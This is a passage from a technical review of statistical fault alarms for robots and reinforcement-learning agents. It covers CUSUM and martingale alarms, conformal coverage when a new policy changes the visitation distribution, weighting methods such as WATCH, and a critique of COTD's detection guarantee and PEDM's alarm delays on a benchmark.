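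#### The effect on CUSUM

A CUSUM alarm responds to several misses close together, so clusters cause false alarms even when the average miss rate is right. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated the size of this effect for defective items on a production line. In their model, the chance of a defect depends on whether the previous item was defective. If defects are read as misses, the results for a constant miss rate of 1% are:

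| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Chance of a miss after a miss | Average steps to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29,249 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 18,465 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 12,661 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 6,988 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2,271 |

A small correlation can do even more harm if it lasts. When the score is the absolute error, the cart's misses at neighbouring steps have a correlation of only 0.05, but a rough stretch raises the miss rate for over a hundred steps. The previous section's CUSUM on misses gives a false alarm about every 1,000 steps when misses are independent, but about every 140 steps on rough floor and about every 280 over both floors.

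#### The effect on a martingale

Clustering also makes a martingale's bets unfair, so Ville's inequality no longer holds. The cautious bettor from the previous section doubles its capital on a miss and loses about 5% of it on a hit. This bet is fair if the chance of a miss is always 5%. But just after a miss, the cart is almost certainly on rough floor, where the chance of another miss is nearly 10%, so the capital grows by about 5% on average at the next step.

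A bettor who starts on rough floor typically reaches a wealth of 100 after about 230 steps there, and about one in five rough stretches lasts that long. Under Ville's inequality, at most 1% of normal runs would raise a false alarm.

#### Correcting for clusters

For the cart, scaling the errors removes the clusters altogether. A designer who doesn't know what causes the clusters can instead change how much each miss counts. Mousavi and Reynolds score each step by how much more likely it is under the raised miss rate than under the normal one, given the previous step. Suppose neighbouring misses have a correlation of 0.2 and the alarm should detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2.5%. A miss after a hit adds 0.92 to the total, but a miss straight after another adds only 0.06, because misses often come in pairs even when nothing is wrong.

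With both alarms set to give one false alarm in about 16,800 steps, the corrected CUSUM detected this rise after 510 steps on average, and the ordinary one after 626. The designer must know the correlation to apply the correction. The correction also uses only the previous step, so it would remove only part of the clustering on the cart's rough floor, where the raised miss rate lasts 143 steps on average.

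## Theory: data produced by the agent's own policy

In the results on correlated steps, the cart kept one policy throughout. If the designer installs a new policy, coverage can fail even though the floor, the wheels and the dynamics model have not changed. The new policy changes the *visitation distribution*, which is how often the cart takes each action in each state. Even a small change of policy can alter this distribution a lot, because a controlled machine runs in a *closed loop*, where its actions affect later states and those states affect later actions.

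### Same dynamics, different coverage

Suppose the cart spends 10% of its calibration steps on rough floor and 90% on smooth floor, with the usual error spreads of 2 cm and 1 cm. The score is the absolute error and the calibration set is large. The threshold c then satisfies

0.9 · P(|Z| > c) + 0.1 · P(|Z| > c/2) = 0.05

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The solution is 2.23 cm. The cart misses on 2.6% of smooth steps and 26.6% of rough ones, which averages to 5%.

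This interval stays the same throughout the table, but the policy changes. The last column is for a cart whose fault increases the spread of its errors by 13.6% on both floors.

| Share of steps on rough floor | Misses, no fault | Misses, spread up 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 10% (as in calibration) | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 14.6% | 18.9% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 32.7% |

A policy that spends half its time on rough floor nearly triples the false-alarm rate per step. A missed fault is harder to notice. If the new policy stays on smooth floor, the intervals miss the faulty cart's next state on exactly 5% of steps, the rate the designer expects from a healthy cart. The designer could detect the fault by comparing this rate with the new policy's normal rate of 2.6%, but only after measuring or calculating that normal rate.

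### How much coverage a new policy can cost

A miss is an event, so a change of policy cannot raise the miss rate by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of transitions. If the dynamics are unchanged, this equals the distance between the visitation distributions. Writing d_cal for the visitation distribution during calibration and d_new for the one under the new policy,

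coverage under the new policy ≥ 1 − α − TV(d_new, d_cal).

When the share of rough floor rises from 10% to 50%, the distance is 0.4 and the guaranteed coverage is only 55%, but actual coverage is 85.4%. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the extra rough steps are misses and none of the smooth steps they replace would have been. Here the miss rates on rough and smooth floor differ by 24 percentage points, so coverage falls by 0.4 × 24, or 9.6 points.

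The designer gets a better bound by comparing scores instead of states, because turning transitions into scores cannot increase the total variation distance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact for robot trajectories. The distributions of absolute errors on the two floors are 0.32 apart, so the old and new mixtures of errors are 0.4 × 0.32 ≈ 0.13 apart, which guarantees 82% coverage. With correctly scaled errors, the distance is zero and the change of policy does not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

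### Weighted conformal prediction

Instead of accepting the loss, the designer can give more weight to calibration steps that resemble those the new policy will produce. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, trace this method to a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues. Let x stand for a state and action, and define the weight

w(x) = d_new(x) / d_cal(x).

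The argument changes one step of the ordinary conformal proof. Suppose the n calibration transitions and the new one are independent, and we shuffle them so that we can't tell which is new.

1. If transition i is the new one, the probability of the whole collection is d_new(xᵢ) P(s′ᵢ | xᵢ) times the product of d_cal(xⱼ) P(s′ⱼ | xⱼ) over all the others. This equals w(xᵢ) times a product that is the same for every i.
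2. The chance that transition i is the new one is therefore w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. With an unchanged policy, every weight is 1 and this chance is the usual 1/(n + 1).
3. Sort all n + 1 scores and add up their chances from the bottom until the total reaches 1 − α. The new score is at or below that point with probability at least 1 − α.
4. The new score is unknown in advance, so the designer treats it as infinite. This can only raise the threshold.

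The dynamics cancel in line 1 because P(s′ | x) is the same in calibration and deployment. The weights therefore correct for a new policy but not for a fault, so the alarm can still detect the fault.

For the cart, a rough step has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a smooth step has weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. With many calibration steps, the weighted threshold is about 3.3 cm, and the interval again misses on 5% of the new policy's steps. Nearly all of those misses are on rough floor, where the miss rate is about 10%, compared with 0.1% on smooth floor.

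Weighting reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb estimates this size by dividing the number of observations by the average squared weight, here 2.78, so 99 calibration steps are equivalent to about 36 unweighted ones. The threshold can also become infinite, because the new step's own weight counts toward the total. When the cart is on rough floor, the new step has weight 5, which is more than 5% of the total if fewer than 9 of the 99 calibration steps were rough. The threshold is then infinite, as happens for about a third of calibration sets.

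#### Where the weights come from

In practice the designer has to estimate the weights. Taufiq and colleagues prove that estimated weights ŵ reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most

Δ = ½ · E|ŵ(x) − w(x)|,

where the average is over the calibration distribution. If the designer expects the new policy to spend 40% of its time on rough floor and the true figure is 50%, the estimated weights are 4 and 2/3. Δ is then 0.1, so the guarantee falls to 85%, although actual coverage is about 93.8%. Setting every estimated weight to 1 gives Δ = 0.4, which is the total variation bound again.

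Step weights depend on where the new policy takes the cart, and this usually requires trial runs or a simulator. Weights for whole episodes are easier, since the dynamics cancel and leave only a product over steps:

w(episode) = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

The designer can calculate a run's weight exactly if both policies are available as probabilities, by multiplying together the ratios of the new policy's probability to the old one's at each step. These products vary enormously. Suppose that each run has ten junctions where the old policy picks the rough branch 10% of the time and the new one picks it 50% of the time. The average squared weight is 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000, so 27,000 calibration runs provide roughly as much information as one run from the new policy.

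Taufiq and colleagues study a related problem, where the prediction does not use the action. In their setting, a new policy changes the distribution of outcomes in a given situation, so the weight depends on the outcome as well. RIQN has this problem because it predicts from observations alone. The weight for a next state s′ is then

w(s, s′) = Σₐ π_new(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) / Σₐ π_old(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

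and calculating it requires a model of the dynamics. This is awkward for an alarm whose purpose is to find out whether those dynamics still hold. Giving the action to the dynamics model removes the difficulty.

#### States absent from calibration

Weighting cannot make up for missing calibration data. If the new policy drives the cart onto gravel and no calibration step was on gravel, w is infinite there, and the only interval with guaranteed coverage includes every position. Taufiq and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every outcome possible under the new policy was also possible under the old one.

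The old interval has no coverage guarantee on gravel. If gravel makes up 2% of the new steps, overall coverage falls by at most two percentage points, but the interval might miss the next state on every gravel step.

### Coverage at every state

None of these corrections would be needed if the interval had at least 95% coverage at each state and action separately. The policy only changes how often each state-action pair occurs, so the average coverage would be at least 95% under any policy. For the cart, an interval of ±1.96 cm on smooth floor and ±3.92 cm on rough floor has a 5% miss rate under every policy.

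With just two types of floor, the designer can guarantee coverage on each by calibrating them separately. Position is harder because it varies continuously. If a 5-metre corridor has a puddle 1 millimetre wide somewhere in it, and 999 calibration steps start at random positions, there is an 82% chance that none starts in the puddle. Without further assumptions, the designer therefore can't rule out a puddle at any particular spot, or say how far the cart would slide in it. An interval with guaranteed coverage at that spot would have to include every position.

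Both Marques and Berenson, and Taufiq and colleagues, cite proofs that no finite calibration set gives useful regions with exact coverage at every state for every possible distribution. Assumptions can rule out cases like the puddle. Taufiq and colleagues show that if the learned quantiles and the weights converge to the true ones, the coverage of a conformalized quantile interval approaches the requested level in nearly every situation as the data grow. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and it requires the network to have learned the quantiles that the designer wanted conformal prediction to check.

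### Local calibration

A more modest aim is correct coverage within each of several groups of similar situations. This protects the alarm when a new policy visits the groups in different proportions, but not when the policy changes the mix of situations within a group.

Marques and Berenson's method, which raised coverage on slippery floor from 62–72% to above 90%, learns how to group transitions. It converts the camera image into a flat map of the ground ahead and compresses this map into six numbers. A decision tree then groups transitions by these numbers, the velocity and the action, so that errors within a group are of similar size. The tree uses 70% of the data and puts at least 300 of those transitions in each group. The other 30% set the thresholds, so a group of the minimum size has roughly 130 transitions to set its threshold.

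The robot's position is deliberately not an input, so the groups can carry over to a new building with similar-looking floors. All the coverage results came from maps absent from the calibration data. When Marques and Berenson removed the image and grouped only by velocity and action, coverage on slippery floor was 89–91%. But the regions on normal floor had about 60 times the ideal volume, because transitions from both kinds of floor fell into the same groups and the slippery ones determined the thresholds.

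They also let a planner use the regions to avoid collisions. The planner reached every goal safely in all 120 runs on four maps. With a single threshold it never did, because the regions were so large that every plan appeared to end in a collision.

This is good evidence for local calibration, but the coverage tests used an evenly spaced grid of states and actions instead of the states the planner visited. The planner slows down on slippery floor, so the states it visits within a group may differ from those on the grid. The theorem assumes that deployment and calibration transitions are exchangeable, and Marques and Berenson make no claim about safety over several steps. They also report that some settings of the image compressor and the tree lead to poor groups and coverage below the target.

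### When calibration influences the policy

So far the designer has chosen the new policy without looking at the calibration data. If a planner prefers narrow prediction regions, its choices depend on that data. Suppose ten lanes of the corridor are equally smooth and the designer calibrates each one on 99 steps. Some lanes will have narrower intervals than others by chance. If the policy always takes the lane with the narrowest interval, the cart's next state typically falls outside the interval on about 8.5% of steps instead of 5%. Marques and Berenson's planner also prefers narrow regions, since its cost function penalises uncertainty.

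*Feedback covariate shift* is a change in inputs that depends on data already observed. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that earlier conformal methods could handle this shift once the policy was fixed, but using the resulting prediction regions to choose the policy introduced a new dependence that invalidated the guarantee.

Their solution is to calibrate the policy itself. It starts with a safe policy π₀ and a new policy π that may perform better. For a limit β, the deployed policy is

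π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)).

A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the new one. The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it step by step. At each value, it reweights the safe policy's data to estimate the average loss and adds a margin for the unseen next observation. It stops before the estimate exceeds the permitted loss α.

Suppose the cart's policy chooses the floor at each step, the interval stays at plus or minus 2.23 cm, and the designer accepts misses on 8% of steps. With unlimited data, the algorithm would stop at a β of about 1.45, where the cart spends 23% of its time on rough floor instead of the 50% it would spend there under the new policy.

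The guarantee assumes that the safe policy's true loss is at most α, that the loss lies between 0 and a known maximum B, and that the designer can calculate the probability of each action under every policy. Average loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures the relative change in β when one calibration observation is replaced. With misses as the loss and α = 0.08, an ε of 0.01 adds less than one percentage point. The theorem requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

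In one experiment, a model chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, one on robot-arm movement. Some examples violated an artificial constraint, and the method kept the violation rate within the permitted 20% while the model's error fell. In another experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limiting the infeasible share improved the results slightly when the limit was above 60%, apparently because the model wasted fewer trials.

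Neither experiment resembles controlling a moving robot. *Conformal Policy Control* requires the distribution of situations to stay stable while the policy changes only the actions. A cart's actions affect where it is later, so the paper's guarantee does not cover its later steps unless the designer treats a whole run as one action.

### Regions with room for a shift

Another approach is to enlarge the region in advance so that it tolerates any shift up to a chosen size. Zhao and colleagues assume that the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most ε. For total variation distance and K calibration scores, the method takes the score at rank

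⌈(K + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉

instead of ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and guarantees at least 1 − α coverage. If ε is as large as α, this rank exceeds K and the region has to include everything. A 95% interval can therefore tolerate a distance of less than 0.05. The cart's new policy is 0.4 away in visits and 0.13 away in scores, so the method gives no usable interval for it.

Zhao and colleagues tested a simulated aircraft's height predictions with a target of 80%. They added noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment, and estimated ε as 0.142. Only the enlarged bound reached the target. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box, and they shifted the box's starting positions by 1 cm in each direction. The old and new starting positions are 0.0975 apart in total variation, but for one set of scores the estimated distance was only 0.051. These estimates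 need scores from deployment, so if a fault is already present when the designer collects them, ε will include the fault's effect.

#### Bounds for each region

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, avoid estimating the shift of the whole distribution. They plan a car's speed near pedestrians, who react to the car. Their method divides the possible inputs into small regions and assumes that within a region, the error distributions at two inputs x and x′ differ by at most L‖x − x′‖ in total variation. If the region has diameter D, no policy can move the average error distribution there by more than LD. Raising the quantile level from 1 − α to 1 − α + LD therefore keeps coverage at 1 − α in that region, provided that LD is smaller than α. (With a finite calibration set, the exact guarantee also needs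 the usual n + 1 correction, which their theorem leaves out.)

The planned speed determines which region applies, and that region's error bound limits the speed. To handle this circular dependence, the planner holds the bounds fixed while it optimises the plan, then looks up the bounds for the new plan. If the new plan violates them, the planner returns the previous plan.

In simulated crossings with up to nine pedestrians and a permitted miss rate of 15%, the car completed 99.5–100% of runs. With a method that adapts its threshold during the run, it completed 92.5–97% when the method used a simple model of the car. Using a model that included wind resistance raised this to 100%, though at lower speeds. When Wang and colleagues set L to zero, which gives ordinary conformal prediction, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Larger values of L reduced this to 0.3%.

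The guarantee depends on the designer choosing L correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that behaviour can change abruptly, as when a pedestrian stops yielding and starts to cross. The cart's behaviour also changes abruptly where the floor changes. A region that includes both floors contains two error distributions 0.32 apart, far more than a 95% interval can absorb, so the regions' borders have to follow the edge of the rough floor.

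#### Generating new calibration data

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the shift itself. A generative model takes a measurable quantity that indicates the current conditions, such as the sideways speed of nearby agents, and produces artificial calibration scores for those conditions. The region then only has to be enlarged enough to cover the difference between the generated and real scores. If that difference is within the assumed limit and the planner always finds a solution, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

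Rahaman and colleagues simulated a vehicle and two moving obstacles under ten sets of conditions, five of which the generative model had not been trained on. Coverage of the enlarged regions stayed close to the 90% target in all ten, while a region calibrated under one fixed set of conditions often led to unsafe runs when the vehicle did not replan. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage had dropped, so a low collision rate is weak evidence of good coverage. They leave for future work the shifts that arise when other agents react to the vehicle.

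#### The cost to an alarm

A larger prediction region suits a planner, which only needs to stay clear of wherever the next state might be. In an alarm, it can reduce false alarms when the policy changes, but it can also hide faults. The enlarged region has at least 95% coverage for every distribution within ε of the calibration distribution, so a shift that small cannot push the miss rate above the permitted 5%, whether a new policy or a fault caused it.

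Suppose the cart's designer wants to tolerate a distance of 0.04, enough for the share of rough floor to rise from 10% to 14%. The designer raises the level from 95% to 99%, which widens the interval from ±2.23 cm to ±3.36 cm. If a fault increases the spread of errors by 51% on both floors, the miss rate rises to only 5%, compared with 17% for the original interval. The designer could still look for a rise above the wider interval's normal miss rate of 1%, but a new policy can also cause that rise, and the designer widened the interval to tolerate new policies.

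Weighting and local calibration are better suited to alarms because they correct for changes in which states the cart visits but not for changes in its dynamics, so changed dynamics still cause next states to fall outside their prediction intervals.

### Separating a new policy from a fault

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, apply weighting to test martingales, so that a change in the inputs alone need not cause an alarm. WATCH replaces the equal weights in the online p-value with normalised weights w̃:

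p = (sum of w̃ᵢ over scores higher than the new one) + θ · (sum of w̃ᵢ over scores equal to it, including itself)

As before, θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The martingale now tests the joint hypothesis that the distribution of outcomes given inputs is unchanged and the weights are correct, rather than testing exchangeability.

A separate martingale monitors only the inputs. When it passes a set level, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses its output to estimate the weights. If only the input martingale reacts, WATCH treats the change as harmless. If only the main martingale reacts, the distribution of outcomes for given inputs has changed. If both react, WATCH's diagnosis is that the inputs have changed too much for weighting to correct.

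Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the ordinary martingale on medical spending data, changing the mix of patients after 500 observations in a way that made prediction easier. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had gone up, while WATCH narrowed its intervals and raised no alarm. When the distribution of outcomes for given inputs changed, WATCH was as fast as the ordinary martingale, with average delays of 116, 190 and 173 observations on three datasets. A method that tracked the miss rate directly, with a similar limit on false alarms, took between 475 and 813 observations.

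For the cart, the inputs are the state and action, and the outcome is the next state. A new policy should then affect only the inputs, and a fault only the outcomes. The table lists the conclusions for five cases, deduced from WATCH's rules rather than from experiments, assuming that each monitor has enough time to react.

| What happened | Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
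| New policy prefers rough floor; floor type is an input | Reacts | Quiet | Harmless change of inputs (right) |
| Worn bearing; inputs look the same | Quiet | Reacts | Changed outcomes (right) |
| Dragging brake; speed is an input | Reacts | Reacts | Extreme change of inputs (wrong) |
| New policy prefers rough floor; floor type is not an input | Quiet | Reacts | Changed outcomes (wrong) |
| Worn bearing; cart infers floor type from vibration | Reacts | Quiet | Harmless change of inputs (wrong) |

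A basic difficulty with closed loops is that each next state is part of the next input, so a fault usually soon changes the inputs too. If a dragging brake makes a cart advance 6 cm instead of 10, the cart also has an unusual speed at the following step. In the medical data, by contrast, one patient's spending has no effect on who the next patient is.

In the fourth case, the dynamics seem to have changed because the inputs leave out whether the floor is rough, which affects the outcome. The policy has changed how often a given position and command occur on rough floor, so the outcomes do change for the inputs WATCH uses.

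The last case is the most worrying because the correction can hide the fault. On smooth floor, a worn bearing already causes errors like those on rough floor. If it also makes the cart vibrate as though the floor were rough, the classifier gives more weight to calibration steps on rough floor. The interval then widens, and the miss rate returns to 5%.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a further problem. If the cart reaches gravel and the weights are exact, the new step has all of the weight, so p equals the random number θ and provides no evidence. By WATCH's theorem, an alarm is unlikely when the weights are correct and the outcomes are unchanged, however far the inputs have moved. WATCH's alarm for an extreme change of inputs therefore depends on the classifier getting the weights wrong. The alarm worked as intended in an image test. It stayed off while a moderate share of the pictures were mildly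 brightened, and went off when 70% were strongly brightened.

Its limit on false alarms also does not apply to successive steps of a run. An early version of the theorem was wrong, and the corrected version requires that each new observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. Successive steps break this condition because a cart's next position depends on its latest position. Whole runs under a fixed policy can meet it, but their weights vary as much as in the example with ten junctions.

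The designer often has a record of when the policy changed, which is better evidence than the input monitor provides. If the inputs shift when nobody has changed the policy, the cause lies in the cart or its surroundings, and treating the shift as harmless would be a mistake. If the agent keeps learning while it runs, the designer has no such record, because the policy changes all the time.

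## Simulated experiments: conformal thresholds and matched normal runs

The theorems so far limit false alarms but don't guarantee that an alarm will sound when something breaks. Prashant and colleagues say their detector, COTD, is guaranteed to catch at least a chosen share of abnormal transitions. They tested it in simulation, where a researcher can inject a fault at a known step and count what the alarm catches.

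### How COTD works

COTD is built from *conditional variational autoencoders*. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses its input into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. The variational kind adds random noise to these numbers, and the conditional kind also gives the encoder and decoder a label. COTD uses the next state as the input and the current state as the label. The autoencoder learns to rebuild next states that often followed a given current state, so it should rebuild an unusual one badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the real next state and the rebuilt one.

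The procedure has four steps:

1. Train five autoencoders, each from different random starting weights, on transitions produced by the trained policy.
2. Run the policy for another M steps, record all five errors at each step, and sort the 5M errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1. The threshold is the error at rank ⌊5Mδ⌋, where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down.
4. For each new transition, compute the five errors. The alarm sounds if none of them is below the threshold.

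Like RIQN, COTD does not take the action as input, so it learns how the machine moves under one policy. Unlike a dynamics model, it takes the next state as input and reconstructs it. An autoencoder that generalises well may therefore reconstruct an abnormal next state accurately, a weakness that Mittag and colleagues mention for autoencoders in general.

### The claimed detection guarantee

According to Prashant and colleagues, this threshold guarantees a true-positive rate (the share of abnormal transitions that the alarm catches) of 1 − δ, or 95% for δ = 0.05. But COTD's threshold is then the 5th percentile of the normal errors, whereas an ordinary conformal alarm puts its threshold near the top of the normal scores. With one autoencoder, about 95% of *normal* transitions have errors at or above COTD's threshold and set off the alarm.

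The reversal may have come from a change of score. Their introduction to conformal prediction uses a score that is high for normal data, so accepting everything above its 5th percentile accepts 95% of normal data. Reconstruction error is low for normal data, and their algorithm reverses the inequality but still uses the 5th percentile, so it accepts only the 5% of normal transitions that the autoencoder reconstructs best. They seem to know the consequence, since they remark that when the guaranteed true-positive rate is high, "the false positive rate is also high".

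The claim can still hold under an extra assumption. Let R be the error on a normal transition, R′ the error on an abnormal one, and c the threshold. Calibration makes P(R ≥ c) about 1 − δ. The detection rate of a single autoencoder is P(R′ ≥ c), which is at least 1 − δ if

P(R′ ≥ c) ≥ P(R ≥ c).

This is true for every threshold if abnormal errors exceed any given size at least as often as normal errors do. Whether they do depends on the fault, so calibration on normal data cannot establish it.

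The cart can show what happens with and without the assumption. Suppose its designer applies COTD's rule to the absolute prediction error on smooth floor, with δ = 0.05. The threshold is then 0.063 cm, and the alarm sounds on these shares of steps:

| Condition | One model | Five models with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 77% |
| Worn bearing doubles the spread | 97.5% | 88% |
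| New sensor filter halves the spread | 90% | 59% |
| Sensor fault cuts the spread to a tenth | 53% | 4% |

The last two changes make errors smaller, so they violate the assumption and the detection rate falls below 95%. The worn bearing satisfies the assumption, and a single model detects 97.5% of the faulty steps, but it also flags 95% of the normal steps.

With five models, the detection rate falls below the guaranteed 95% even for the worn bearing. The alarm doesn't go off if any model's error is below the threshold, so each added model can cause a missed detection. In the worst case the models' 5% miss rates add up, so five models guarantee a detection rate of only 1 − 5 × 0.05, or 75%, and twenty models guarantee no detection at all. If the models always made identical errors, the ensemble would behave like one model. Real ensembles fall somewhere between the two columns, because their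 errors share the randomness of the observed next state. Prashant and colleagues are right that a larger ensemble lowers the false-positive rate, but the guaranteed true-positive rate doesn't stand as they argue, because an added model with the same threshold can only lower both rates.

No other alarm rule could make a guarantee for every possible shift useful. An alarm can be more likely under a fault than on a normal step by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of transitions. For a brake that drags by a thousandth of a millimetre, this distance is almost zero. A rule that has a 95% chance of detecting any shift, however mild, must therefore also flag about 95% of normal steps. Sounding the alarm at random on 95% of steps would meet the same guarantee.

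A designer can still use COTD's autoencoders in a standard conformal alarm by taking the smallest of the five errors as each transition's score and setting the threshold at the usual high rank. This limits false alarms if the transitions are exchangeable, but it does not guarantee detection. COTD's calibration transitions are consecutive steps of the same process, so the limit on false alarms would require a correction for dependence or calibration by whole runs.

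### COTD's results

Prashant and colleagues tested COTD in LunarLander, Ant, CartPole and Pendulum. In each environment they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 in which they randomly disturbed the agent's actions, and 500 in which they randomized the physical parameters. The pole in CartPole, for instance, was half a metre long in training and anywhere from 0.1 to 5 metres in the randomized episodes. Most of the parameter ranges include the training value, so some "altered" episodes may have been nearly normal.

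In a second test, also using the unaltered episodes, the detector had to tell rarely visited, erratic states from familiar ones. The table gives the AUCs for both tests. DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics from a window of recent observations and scores how unusual they are. UBOOD measures the uncertainty of a learning agent's own networks.

| Environment | COTD, altered | PEDM, altered | DEXTER, altered | COTD, rare states | UBOOD, rare states |
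|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.936 | 0.877 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.823 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.771 | 0.755 |

COTD has the highest AUC for altered environments in all four simulations, but its lead outside LunarLander is small. When only the actions were disturbed, DEXTER had a higher AUC than COTD in three of the four. COTD's overall AUC averages both tests, while PEDM's and DEXTER's include only altered environments, so the overall ranking compares scores from different tests.

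An AUC is computed over all thresholds, so it does not depend on δ and cannot be used to test the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues give no true-positive or false-positive rate at any fixed δ. Their protocol ends an episode at the first alarm. With δ = 0.05, nearly every normal episode would have ended within its first few steps, so they probably did not use so small a value. They leave lowering the false-positive rate to future work. Aljaafari and colleagues later described the method as offering "distribution-free detection guarantees" and warned that it is sensitive to a badly specified model. Even with a perfect model, however, the guarantee depends on how a fault changes the errors.

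### Comparing each faulty step with a normal twin

Using the steps before a fault as the normal comparison for later steps in the same run can inflate the AUC. A LunarLander flight ends with a landing, and if landing is harder to predict than descent, scores will rise late in the run even without a fault.

OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag and colleagues, July 2026) avoids this with *matched-time* comparison. It pairs each faulty run with a normal run that has the same random seed, then compares their scores at the same time steps after the fault begins. The fault always begins at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps.

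For sensor faults, the benchmark records a normal run and then alters the recorded readings. The policy never receives the false readings, so these tests leave out the closed loop. In a real flight, the policy would respond to a false altitude and change the flight path. For faults in the actions or dynamics, the simulator applies the fault during the flight, and the faulty run can end up far from the matched normal run. A high score may then come from an unfamiliar state rather than an abnormal transition. The detector with the best AUC for a stuck engine command, 0.919, measured only how unusual each state was.

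#### Detecting faults that are not there

Mittag and colleagues also checked how misleading an ordinary comparison would have been. They took entirely normal runs, labelled every step from 166 onwards as faulty, and computed each detector's AUC on these false labels. If the scores within a run were exchangeable, the AUC would average 0.5.

For seven of the eight detectors, the 95% confidence interval excluded 0.5. A detector that measures how fast neighbouring trajectories diverge reached 0.812 with no fault present. PEDM and four other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. A detector based on the density of states scored 0.376, which means its scores tended to fall as the flight went on.

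This is direct evidence that normal scores at different times are not exchangeable, which affects an alarm's false-alarm rate. Suppose the early and late scores are both Gaussian with the same spread. An AUC of 0.675 then means that the late scores are higher by 0.64 standard deviations on average. If the designer sets a 5% threshold on scores from the first third of normal runs, about 16% of the later normal steps will exceed it. If the designer pools whole runs, the average false-alarm rate is 5%, but the alarm sounds on 1.6% of early steps and 6.7% of late ones.

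Comparing each faulty run with a matched normal run removed most of the divergence detector's apparent ability to detect faults. Its AUC over the nine faults was 0.901 when compared with earlier steps of the same run, but 0.539 when compared with the matched run. PEDM's AUC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Matching works because whole runs are exchangeable, so the scores of different normal runs at the same time step come from the same distribution.

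### PEDM: a good ranking and a late alarm

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) from several networks, each trained on a different resampling of the normal transitions. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state. PEDM draws samples from all these distributions and uses the squared distance from the observed next state to the nearest sample as its score:

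score = min over networks m and samples k of ‖s′ − ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

PEDM's distance to the nearest sample handles normal randomness better than RIQN's average distance. Suppose a perfect PEDM draws 50 samples for the cart. On smooth floor, the farthest sample on each side is about 2.25 cm from the prediction, so an observation within that range usually has a sample very close to it and scores almost zero. On rough floor, the samples spread twice as far. The score is therefore roughly how far the cart is outside an interval of ±2.25 cm on smooth floor or ±4.5 cm on rough floor.

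Mittag and colleagues explain that PEDM's alarm was slow in OOD-RL-Bench, taking an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal transitions. With n exchangeable held-out transitions, this is a conformal threshold with α = 1/(n + 1), so 3,000 transitions would allow about one false alarm in 3,000 steps. Adding held-out normal data can raise this threshold but not lower it, so it tends to slow the alarm.

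As with episode maxima, the most erratic part of a run sets the threshold for the whole run. Suppose the cart's designer holds out 3,000 steps, half on each floor, and uses the largest absolute error as the threshold. It will typically be about 7 cm and come from the rough floor. With a worn bearing on smooth floor, an error that large would take about 2,200 steps on average to appear. If all 3,000 steps were on smooth floor, the threshold would be about 3.7 cm and the average wait about 15 steps. Ground contact may have had the same effect in LunarLander, since learned models' prediction errors tend to rise there.

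The delays varied by fault. For the four faults on which PEDM had the best AUC, they compare with the fastest detector's like this:

| Fault | PEDM: AUC | PEDM: mean delay | Fastest detector: AUC | Fastest detector: mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement scaled up | 0.927 | 297 steps | 0.899 | 27 steps |
| Scaling that grows gradually | 0.869 | 326 steps | 0.799 | 81 steps |
| Late readings | 0.697 | 323 steps | 0.533 | 73 steps |
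| Scaling only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | never sounded | 0.470 | 146 steps |

An episode with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps. When every movement was scaled up, a detector that summarises recent readings ranked faulty steps almost as well as PEDM and sounded eleven times sooner. In the last row, the fastest detector had an AUC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so it was probably sounding for reasons unrelated to the fault. Most of the other detectors set their thresholds at a high percentile of the normal scores, which permits more false alarms than PEDM's threshold at the maximum, so their delays are not directly comparable with PEDM's.

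Lowering PEDM's threshold would raise the alarm earlier but cause more false alarms. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would also flag 38% of normal steps at the same times, averaged over the nine faults. PEDM was also better at detecting more severe faults. Its AUC was 0.61 when movements were scaled up by 15%, and it reached 0.93 only when they were 2.2 times their normal size.

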